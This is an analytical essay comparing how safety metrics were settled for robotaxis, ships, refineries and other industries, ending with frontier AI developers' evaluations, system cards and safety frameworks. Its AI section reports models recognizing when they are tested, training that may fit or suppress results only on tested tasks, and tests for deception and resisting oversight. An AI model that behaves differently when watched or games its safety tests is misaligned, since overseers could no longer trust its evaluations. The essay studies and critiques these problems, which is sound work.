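On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

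*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, but if that is true, the incidents would not have affected its crash rate even with freeways included.

An average can also hide a serious weakness that does cause crashes. Suppose that one mile in every thousand runs past roadworks, and that there a fleet has ten times the human rate of injury crashes, or 37.7 per million miles. On all other roads it matches Waymo's 0.67. Its overall rate is then

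0.999 × 0.67 + 0.001 × 37.7 ≈ 0.71.

The headline figure would fall only from 82 to 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though road workers faced much greater danger. A fleet is especially prone to this kind of weakness because its cars run similar software. If one car misreads a row of cones, others may too until engineers fix the software.

The DMV could act on this pattern without an agreed metric because the rules it adopted in April had authorized it to restrict where and how fast a company's cars may drive. Its new reports might still omit similar incidents, since a car that rolls smoothly into a closed lane has not braked hard, stalled or hit anything. Such an incident would appear in the data only if the software registered a malfunction or a police officer issued a notice for a traffic violation.

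It is harder to say whether the suspension made people safer overall. Some riders will have traveled by human-driven car instead, and Waymo has not driven enough freeway miles to show whether its cars are safer there than human drivers.

### Who made comparison possible

Waymo supplied the mileage needed to turn crash reports from regulators into crash rates, and it lets anyone download its data and check its calculations. Fung and colleagues observed that disclosure tends to improve when some companies benefit from it, as Waymo clearly does. A company with a bad record has an incentive not to disclose. Researchers could compare Cruise with human drivers because a regulator had collected Cruise's mileage.

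Academics and insurers then tested the comparison in different ways. Researchers, including some at Waymo, also agreed on a checklist for such studies, called RAVE, which is on its way to becoming an international standard. This work all used data that companies had published or reported while the methods were still disputed, so it gives little support to P4's assumption that disclosure can wait until a metric is agreed.

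Twelve years after California's first rules, there is still no federal requirement to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues say their method of reading every narrative is unsustainable as fleets grow, and IIHS says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. There is also no agreement on which human drivers to use as the benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

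People also disagree about how much safer than a human a driverless car should be. The DMV accepts that no single safety standard covers all of automated driving. It therefore requires companies seeking a driverless permit to describe the standards and methods they used and explain how their evidence shows the car is safe.

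## Who writes the standard and how long it takes: ships, refineries and the cases compared

California lets each robotaxi company choose its own safety standard as long as the company explains it. From 1876 British law treated merchant ships similarly. Most had to carry a mark showing how deeply they would be loaded, but the owner chose where to put it, and Parliament took another 14 years to set the position. American refineries got an agreed measure of dangerous leaks, fires and explosions just five years after a 2005 disaster, but oil companies held most of the votes on the committee that wrote it. According to P4, the metric will be adequate as well as reasonably prompt, and whether it is adequate depends partly on who writes it.

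### How deep is too deep?

A ship's freeboard is the height of its deck above the waterline. A heavily loaded ship has little freeboard, so waves wash over the deck more easily. It also has less reserve buoyancy, the watertight volume above the waterline that gives the ship its margin against sinking. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll line* describes an early rule of thumb from 1835, when Lloyd's Register, a society that inspects and classes ships, called for three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold. A ship with a 20-foot hold therefore needed five feet of freeboard. The rule was voluntary and covered only ships classed by the society.

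Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and member of Parliament, took up the campaign against overloading in 1870 and made it famous with his book *Our Seamen* in 1873. He was careless with facts. Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, recounts that Plimsoll told a royal commission there had been three official inquiries into shipwrecks in 1869, when there had been 37. (Glover is descended from the brother of a shipowner who wrote a rebuttal of Plimsoll's book, but the commission made this correction itself.)

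The commission declined in 1873 to recommend a legal load line that depended only on the ratio of freeboard to depth of hold. It had a good technical reason. Picture a box-shaped ship 200 feet long, 30 feet wide and 20 feet deep. With five feet of freeboard, a quarter of its 120,000 cubic feet is above water. Now add a closed-in structure on deck, 8 feet high and half the length of the ship, which contributes another 24,000 cubic feet. To keep a quarter of the new total above water, the ship needs 36,000 cubic feet of reserve buoyancy, and the hull has to supply only 12,000 of it:

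12,000 / (200 × 30) = 2 feet of freeboard.

The owner could load this ship three feet deeper and carry about 500 tons more cargo. But if a storm smashed the structure on deck, only a tenth of the hull's volume would remain above water. Experts had to decide how much credit to give such structures, and they could not work this out from a simple ratio. The season also mattered, since a ship crossing the North Atlantic needs more freeboard in winter than in summer.

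The experts disagreed about how much freeboard was enough. Anyone with a ruler could measure a ship's freeboard, so their disagreement was no reason to keep the measurement from the crew.

### The owner's mark

Plimsoll's own bill for a fixed load line failed by three votes in 1874. When the government dropped a weaker bill the next summer, he shook his fist in the prime minister's face in the House of Commons. The public took his side, and within weeks Parliament passed a temporary law, which it made permanent in 1876. The law's load line provision came from Charles Norwood, a shipowner and member of Parliament who had sued Plimsoll over *Our Seamen*. It required owners to mark the depth beyond which they did not intend to load.

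Leaving the choice to owners fitted the government's view that owners should be fully responsible for their ships. Critics of Plimsoll's plan for official certificates of seaworthiness had pointed out that a certificate would shield a negligent owner from legal action. This objection is serious and resembles NHTSA's worry that buyers would trust a government tire grade too much.

Glover writes that many people derided the mark as a farce, and the senior official at the Board of Trade, the department responsible for shipping, told a parliamentary committee in 1880 that it should be abolished. Some owners apparently painted the line on the funnel, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll line*. An honest owner's mark let a sailor see whether the captain had loaded past the owner's limit, but a reckless owner could draw the line higher. Any effect on deaths at sea would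 be hard to isolate, because the same law let the Board of Trade detain unseaworthy ships.

The better measure came mostly from elsewhere. Benjamin Martell, the chief surveyor of Lloyd's Register, drew up his first freeboard tables in 1873, before the owner's mark existed, and based them on reserve buoyancy. He then had surveyors record how low ships sat in various ports, and by January 1882 he had tables for every type of vessel. In late 1883 the Board of Trade appointed a committee of experts under Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the navy, and in August 1885 the committee unanimously agreed on a set of tables. Discussions with shipowners and shipbuilders led to changes in Martell's version before the Board issued tables in 1886. An 1890 law made these tables compulsory.

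The owner's mark therefore contributed little to the science, but it probably made the final law easier to pass, because ships already carried a disc with a line through it and Parliament only had to change who decided the line's height. This benefit was modest, and a minimum freeboard based on the 1835 rule might have saved more lives in the meantime, although it would have been unfair to some well-built ships.

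### The wrong safety figure at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Shortly before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid shot out of a vent stack, its vapor ignited, and the blast killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Concludes American Petroleum Institute Has Made "Acceptable" Progress on Recommendation* (2012) notes that the explosion happened on the day of a luncheon to celebrate the site's low injury rate.

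The rate in question is a standard American measure:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked.

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so an injury rate of 1 means one injury a year per hundred workers. The rate leaves out deaths. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), 23 people died at the site in the 30 years before the explosion, including three in 2004, and BP raised the site's bonuses despite those three deaths. The bonus plan for 2003 and 2004 based half of the total on costs and a tenth on safety, and the injury rate was its only safety measure.

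Even a rate that included deaths would have been a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, vehicles and similar accidents that hurt one person at a time. A company can reduce them with better handrails and more careful workers while its pipes corrode and its alarms stop working. Explosions are also too rare to show up in an annual rate. Suppose one refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year and another has a 1 in 20 chance. The second is 50 times as likely to explode in a given year, but it has a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of getting through five years without an explosion, and its injury rate over those years could be just as low.

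BP had better information. An internal study in 2002 counted more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and warned of a major accident, but rated the site's personal safety as excellent. In over three-quarters of the tower's startups during the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range its level gauge could read, and operators did not report it. The refinery's process safety group, which worked on preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, tracked overdue repairs, equipment inspections and tests of relief valves. None of these figures affected anyone's bonus. In 2004, the head of that group and two other BP engineers published a warning that counting days away from work was a poor way to judge process safety.

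P3 compares misleading figures with no figures, but BP's managers would have had a figure anyway. They used the injury rate, which was agreed and reliable but measured something other than the danger at issue. They would have learned more about that danger from a rough count of leaks, although it would have been much harder to compare across companies.

### What the investigators asked for

BP set up an outside panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, at the urging of the Chemical Safety Board. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP's reliance on injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence", and noted that other companies used them in the same way. It told BP to work with regulators, unions and the rest of the industry on an agreed set of indicators. These would include lagging indicators, which count past failures such as leaks,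 and leading indicators, which show whether safeguards are in working order, such as the share of inspections done on time.

The panel also told BP's board to report publicly on the company's process safety, and did not require the board to wait for the agreed indicators.

The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue fines. In March 2007 it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers, the main refinery union, to write a national standard together. The standard was to include indicators for nationwide public reporting. The board also wanted government, environmental groups, public interest groups and scientists on the committee.

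API started work in May 2008 and published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, on April 22, 2010. Two days earlier, an explosion had destroyed the Macondo drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Company executives had flown to the rig partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to missed work.

### How API RP 754 works

*API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (Keim, 2012) describes the standard's four tiers. The first two cover unplanned or uncontrolled releases of material that hurt people, affect the community, damage property or exceed a set quantity.

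| Tier | What it covers | Who gets the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Releases with more serious consequences | The public, through yearly company reports; a summary for each site's neighbors |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | The same as for Tier 1 |
| 3 | Warnings, such as a breached operating limit, a triggered safety system or a smaller leak | The site's employees; its neighbors if the site chooses |
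| 4 | The state of safeguards, such as inspections, training and emergency drills | The same as for Tier 3 |

Companies define their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, because a plant that blends liquids faces different dangers from one that runs violent reactions under high pressure. Only Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions, so only they allow comparison. The rate uses the same formula as the injury rate, with releases in place of injuries. AFPM's *754 performance metrics*, published by a refiners' trade association, gives 92 Tier 1 events and about 269.7 million working hours at 95 refineries in 2022:

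92 × 200,000 / 269,700,000 ≈ 0.068.

That is about one Tier 1 event per refinery per year, which is too few to judge a single site quickly. If events occur at random, an average refinery will have none in 37 percent of years, and one twice as dangerous will have none in 14 percent. By the rule of thumb used for driverless cars, it would take about four years of data to distinguish the more dangerous refinery's record from chance. Tier 3 events are more frequent and would give an earlier warning, but companies do not have to count them in the same way or publish them.

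### Who voted and what they left out

The union left the talks in August 2009. *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API* (Dittrick, 2009) reports the union's complaint that 22 oil companies had one vote each while union representatives had three in total, and that API had kept out environmental and public interest groups. The two sides also disagreed about how much to publish. API answered that it had followed the approved procedures and that the union's demands were part of its strategy for national wage bargaining. API's claim about bargaining is at least plausible, because the talks also covered a second standard, on fatigue and overtime.

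The votes affected what the metric counted. *Leading and Lagging Indicator Metrics*, by the union's Nibarger (2012), describes a dispute over flares, which burn off gas that a plant cannot safely contain. The majority decided that gas sent to a working flare was not normally a reportable release, because the system had worked as intended. The union replied that a flare is the last line of defense and that several things must go wrong before a plant needs it. In April and May 2010, BP's Texas City refinery sent more than 500,000 pounds of hydrocarbons to a flare over 40 days, and by Nibarger's account this would not have counted in Tier 1 or 2.

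There is a good argument for the majority's rule. If every use of a flare hurt a refinery's score, operators might hesitate to use it, and the 2005 explosion happened at a vent stack that had no flare. But publishing a count of flaring separately from the main score would have informed the public with less of that risk.

According to Nibarger, an early draft said that transparency could be "counterproductive at national level", and some members doubted that the public knew enough to use the figures. Keim gave the American Petroleum Institute's (API's) public position to the Chemical Safety Board in 2012, saying that any system of measurement needs a period of validation before publication. He expected API to publish industry totals for 2012, results for unnamed companies for 2013 and results for named companies for 2014. This was a respectable argument for waiting, and it included dates.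 But *API Process Safety Event (PSE) Public Reporting*, which covers 2011 to 2025, still gives only national totals, so somebody who lives beside a refinery cannot use them to compare it with others.

In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board praised the standard's tiers and its inclusion of contractors, who can make up half the workforce. But it found that the committee had too many industry members and no statisticians, and had not addressed whether so few events could support valid conclusions. It still accepted the standard as progress. A decade later, the Board closed the case in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), while noting that the committee had never included the range of members the Board had asked for.

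API's Tier 1 rate fell 53 percent, from 0.123 in 2011 to 0.057 in 2025. Its five-year average, which is less sensitive to lucky years, has fallen 33 percent since 2012 but has leveled off recently. A change in definition may explain part of the fall. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that a revision raised the damage needed for a fire or explosion to count in Tier 1 from $25,000 to $100,000. API's totals also depend on which companies take part. In 2011, AFPM covered 105 refineries and API covered 75. AFPM's rate was 26 percent higher that year, so the refineries missing from API's figures were probably worse than average.

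### Nine industries compared

Each starting date in this table is when the risk was first clearly recognized or when the law first required disclosure. "Early figures" means whatever the public received before a standard was settled or, for tires and refineries, under the first standard.

| Case | Risk recognized or disclosure required | First disclosure | Settled standard | Who pushed | Who resisted | Effect of early figures |
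| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tires | 1966 | 1979 | 1975 rule, in force from 1979 | Congress, consumer groups, courts | Tire companies, at times NHTSA | Showed large differences in wear; small ones unreliable |
| Car rollovers | 1973 | 2001 | 2003 | Consumers Union, some in Congress | Carmakers, some in Congress | Identified top-heavy vehicles; effect on designs unclear |
| Cigarettes | Early 1950s | 1957 | 1966–67, abandoned 2008 | Magazines, makers of low-tar brands | FTC until 1966 | Measured tar fell; benefit to smokers doubtful |
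| Reactors | 1957 | 1957, harm only | Safety goals in 1986 | Congress, antinuclear campaigners | Atomic Energy Commission, industry | Some alarm; orders for reactors still grew |
| Hospitals | 1986 | 1986 | New York, 1992; none nationally then | Journalists, New York's health department | Associations of doctors and hospitals | Safer surgery, but some very sick patients probably lost treatment |
| Chemical plants | 1986 | Late 1980s | Pounds set by law; toxicity weights still disputed | Congress, later campaigners | Parts of industry | Probably helped cut releases |
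| Driverless cars | 2014 | Mid-2010s | None | California, NHTSA, Waymo | Companies, over takeovers and confidential details | Takeover rates misled; crash reports were useful |
| Ships | 1835 | 1876, owner's mark | 1890 | Plimsoll, Lloyd's Register | Board of Trade officials, some shipowners | Little direct effect; eased the final law |
| Refineries | 2005 | Early 2010s | 2010 | Chemical Safety Board, Baker panel, union | Oil companies, over how much to publish | Serious releases fell; too few events to judge single sites |

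The time from the starting date to a settled standard ranges from five years for refineries to 55 for ships. Chemical plants had no wait, because Congress chose pounds as the unit and left the harder question of toxicity for later.

The final technical work usually took much less time than the whole wait for a standard. Reed's committee produced its load line tables in less than two years, API developed its tiers in two, and NHTSA developed its rollover driving test in under three after Congress ordered one. These periods understate the technical work required, because the people involved could draw on earlier work such as Martell's years of measurements. Still, most of the delay came from disagreement about whether to have a metric, and on whose terms.

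Companies' opinions of a metric also tended to depend on how it would affect them. Carmakers favored the static stability factor when the alternative was a minimum standard and opposed it when the alternative was no rating. Cigarette makers defended the tar test until regulators dropped it.

### What ended each vacuum

A lawsuit forced NHTSA to propose the tire rule it later adopted, and another made the records of New York's heart surgeons public. The threat of a lawsuit led the Atomic Energy Commission to release its hidden accident study. The scandal over Firestone tires ended the deadlock on rollover ratings, and the deaths at Texas City led to the refinery standard. Magazines that ran their own tests gave smokers the first tar figures. Legislators settled the matter by statute for chemicals and ships. Driverless cars still have no agreed metric, but Waymo, which had good results, published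 the mileage that made its crash reports useful.

New York's publication of death rates for whole hospitals comes closest to the process P4 describes. The state's health department worked out its risk adjustment before it published anything, which took less than two years and needed no lawsuit. But the department was already gathering the data and meant to use them, which is different from waiting for someone else to agree on a method.

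In the other cases, agreement came slowly or not at all without outside pressure. Pressure did not guarantee a good metric. Smoking-machine results misled people for decades, and the refinery standard left out much of what the Chemical Safety Board had asked for. When disclosure has to wait for agreement, those who would rather not disclose gain influence over when the metric is agreed and what it measures.

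### Limits of the comparison

These nine cases are not a random sample. Each led to lawsuits, hearings or investigations, which industries face when something has gone wrong. If engineers in another industry had noticed a danger, agreed on a test without a dispute and published the results, few historians would have had reason to write about it. The cases therefore show that waiting often failed in industries where people fought over disclosure, but not how often it works overall.

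Loose grain can shift in a storm and capsize a ship. Glover reports that from 1860 insurers in New York issued rules for stowing it, and an owner who ignored them could not insure the cargo. In 1880 Britain passed a law to make compulsory what most shipowners there already did. The rules governed conduct and did not produce a score, but they show that businesses can agree on a safety standard among themselves when someone with money at stake insists on it.

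Eight of the nine cases are mainly American, and three involve the same agency, NHTSA. American courts and freedom of information laws forced disclosure in several of these disputes. Disclosure might have taken longer in a country where these were weaker, or less time where regulators could simply impose a test.

How long each standard took also depends on which event is chosen as the start. The load line took 55 years counting from the rule of 1835, but 17 counting from the royal commission of 1873. The refinery standard took five years counting from Texas City, but ten counting from three accidents in 2000 at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. BP had already learned from those accidents that it needed separate measures for major hazards.

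## What frontier AI developers measure and what they publish

Frontier AI developers have no shared safety figure like the refineries' Tier 1 rate, which every company calculates in the same way. Leading developers run many safety tests and publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. California's SB 53, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a frontier model. Each company bases its assessments on its own safety framework, a policy on which dangers to test for and what to do if a model crosses a threshold. The British law of 1876 similarly required a load line but let the shipowner decide where to put it.

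The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared what nine developers had disclosed by June 3, 2026. Some have since released stronger models.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran one called TroubleshootingBench on its model GPT-5.5. It illustrates the usual steps:

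1. The developer describes a threat. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably have experiments fail, so a model that can explain why might help.
2. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the threat. Experts wrote out 52 laboratory procedures, and the test asks three questions about each, or 156 in all.
3. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which developers call elicitation. They may give it software tools, more time to reason or several attempts. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests.
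4. People take the same test to provide a baseline. Twelve experts with PhDs answered the questions, and an expert at the 80th percentile got 36.4 percent right.
5. The developer decides, ideally before testing, which results would count as dangerous.
6. Its staff weigh the results of many tests and make a judgment.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's biological capability "High", one level below "Critical". The model beat human baselines on some knowledge tests but scored below OpenAI's thresholds on proxies for independent laboratory and design work.

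A high score is usually stronger evidence than a low one. Solving a task shows that a model can do it, unless the answer was in its training data, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### From cyberattacks to deception

By the summer of 2026, the four developers with the fullest reports had reached these judgments about their flagship models:

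| Subject | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | No formal threshold; similar to the previous model | High, below Critical | Past the alert threshold, below the critical level | Moderate |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Too close to call for known weapons; below the threshold for new ones | High, below Critical | Below the alert threshold | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
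| Automating AI research | Below the threshold | Below High | Below the alert threshold | Moderate or lower |
| Deceiving people or resisting oversight | Risk "very low" | No level; no severe misbehavior found | Below an exploratory alert threshold | Moderate or lower |

Readers can't tell from the labels which model is more dangerous, because Meta rates the risk that remains after safeguards, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rate their models' abilities, each on its own scale.

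Cyberattacks are the easiest of these to test. In a typical exercise, testers hide a secret piece of text in a computer system, and the model either retrieves it or doesn't, so scoring takes little judgment. The tests have become more realistic. OpenAI built 15 simulated networks for its models to attack from start to finish, and Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 try to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert more than ten hours to break into. The model got about as far as an expert would in five hours. Even this result does not show how often criminals would succeed with the model's help.

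Help with making biological weapons is harder to measure, because most of the tests are done on a screen and making a weapon takes practical laboratory skill. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the link between its tests and real-world risk is an open question, since written tests measure that skill poorly.

A human uplift trial is a more direct method. Researchers randomly assign some people to use an AI model and others to use only the internet, then compare their results. If 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second complete a task, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Panoplia Laboratories ran such a trial with novices doing physical laboratory work, using models that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6. But the Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models it reviewed, including Opus 4.7.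 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 crossed the threshold for helping with known weapons, and it applied safeguards anyway.

Developers also test how much work a model can do on its own, especially AI research, because a model that speeds up research could lead to more dangerous models before anyone is ready to assess them. They rely on different evidence. OpenAI uses 30 machine-learning competitions and 20 problems from its own research that had each delayed senior staff by at least a day. Google DeepMind uses a set of seven research tasks that take human engineers several hours each, but it left out two because they need internet access. Anthropic runs similar tests but based its decision instead on a general index of AI capability, which showed no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and on a company official's judgment that the model was not close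 to replacing its researchers. Tasks that take hours or days may reveal little about whether a model can run a project for months.

There is no settled method for measuring a model's tendency to deceive people or resist oversight. Google DeepMind mainly tests ability, using four challenges on acting unnoticed and 11 on whether the model understands its own situation. A model's tendencies matter less while it cannot evade monitoring, but once it can, developers need to know whether it would.

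OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for misbehavior by replaying real coding sessions from inside the company with the model doing the work. Software simulated the tools' responses, and OpenAI graded any misbehavior by severity. GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, but OpenAI found nothing severe. Coding sessions are only one of many situations in which a model might misbehave, so the result is weak evidence about the others. Google DeepMind calls its own thresholds in this area exploratory and has not said how much risk it would accept.

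### Different setups and tests that max out

Small changes to a test can transform the result. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a hacking challenge each time it tries. With one attempt per challenge, its expected score is 20 percent. If it gets 12 attempts and needs to succeed only once, its expected score is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

Developers' methods differ this much in practice. On challenges of this kind, Anthropic reported how often Opus 4.7 succeeded in a single attempt, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts, and Meta reported results for attempt limits from one to 30. All are reasonable, since a real attacker can often try again, but comparing the headline scores will mislead readers.

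The format of the questions matters too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a virology test that asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent. When SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later asked the same models to identify every right answer, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent, a real improvement that the easier format had hidden.

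Readers can rarely correct for differences like these. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers or the amount of randomness in them. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside group had published results. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' records contained 16.6 percent of them. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had scored the same model on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold.

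Most of these benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger. The study also drew heavily on leaderboards and databases, so some of the missing settings may be public elsewhere, and it did not distinguish disagreement due to chance from real disagreement. But a developer must choose these settings to run the test, so it could publish them with little extra work.

Models also become too capable for the tests to tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of a set of 35 hacking challenges from the benchmark Cybench on a single attempt, so a far more capable model could hardly score higher. Anthropic reports that the latest models have maxed out nearly all tests of this type, and GPT-5.5 did the same to OpenAI's set. The fishhook test for rollovers took several years to reach the point where every car passed and it no longer distinguished between them. A harder test can separate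 the models again, but its scores won't be comparable with the old ones.

### Models that recognize tests and training that fits them

AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Its main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

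That study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. Models also do this unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. Several research teams have changed models' safety-related behavior by altering the internal signals that accompany this awareness. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues which found that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

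A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it can tell that nothing in the test is real. This uncertainty has already deprived the public of some information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

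Training can also improve a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, most simply when the test questions end up in the training data. Meta guarded against this on one benchmark by removing the relevant material from Muse Spark's training data and cutting off internet access during the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite evidence that companies have tried several versions of a model and in effect fitted it to particular benchmarks. That evidence concerns general ability, where a high score helps sales, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that something similar might happen with safety tests.

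Developers would rather see low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports that it experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. If the model really lost those skills, it became safer. If the training suppressed them only on the kinds of task that appear in tests, the scores would fall without making the model less dangerous, much as ventilation holes lowered cigarettes' tar ratings without making them safer to smoke. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

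### What the system cards leave out

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Its items include how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, how well people did on it and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. At most 23 of its 28 items apply to any one test. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test was good.

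Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all worked on the checklist, then applied it to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting independently before all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. The best-reported test of o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and no more than 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

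For 16 of the 23 items, at least one card partly met the requirement, so companies could have closed much of the gap by copying one another. No card satisfied the other seven. None gave sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic's card, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers cannot tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

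Google DeepMind's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the most useful comparison, which the card had omitted. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. One of these comparisons overstates Gemini's relative performance, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

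Three cards from 2025 cannot represent the industry at the end of 2026, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's review of newer models found human baselines and fairly detailed accounts of elicitation at the leading companies, but little or nothing at several others. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got an F. Z.ai had published its model's score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark that Anthropic uses to assess cyber risk, but it presented the score as a sign of the model's ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

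The evidence collected for each company is more informative than its overall grade. The experts chose their own weights, and one indicator recorded whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is more a political position than a safety practice.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compared the benchmarks that developers reported for seven leading models. Nearly all the developers published results on the standard tests of ability. On nine benchmarks for safety, fairness, honesty and similar qualities, only five of the 63 possible entries were filled, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two. The report's table probably undercounts, since it shows nothing for xAI's Grok 4.1, although the Future of Life Institute found results for two of the listed benchmarks in that model's card. The table also leaves out developers' own safety tests, so it shows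 a lack of comparable results more than a lack of testing.

### Thresholds without numbers

A test result affects a company's decisions only if the company has said how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

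Quantitative thresholds of danger were especially scarce, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for them. In a typical framework, the company promises to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker but does not say how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI was more specific about AI that improves itself. Its threshold is a leap as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

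No company scored above 10 percent for quantitative thresholds on its safeguards against misuse. Such a threshold might require that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeed less than 1 percent of the time. No framework included a limit on acceptable risk that combined probability and harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not specify what probability of it would be tolerable. The reactor study of 1957 had a similar gap, with a figure for the harm but only a guess at the probability.

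A company can withdraw numbers it has published. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, and the company's Grok 4 model scored above those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company with good practices and a vague document would score badly. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. But the Future of Life Institute's review, which included newer frameworks, also found that thresholds were rarely quantitative.

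### Missing metrics and missing information

Some of these gaps exist because nobody knows how to fill them. No test can yet establish how often a model would deceive people when it believes the stakes are real, or how much a model raises the chance of a catastrophe. Fairness is hard to score universally because, as Stanford HAI points out, a measure suited to a hiring tool may not suit a medical one.

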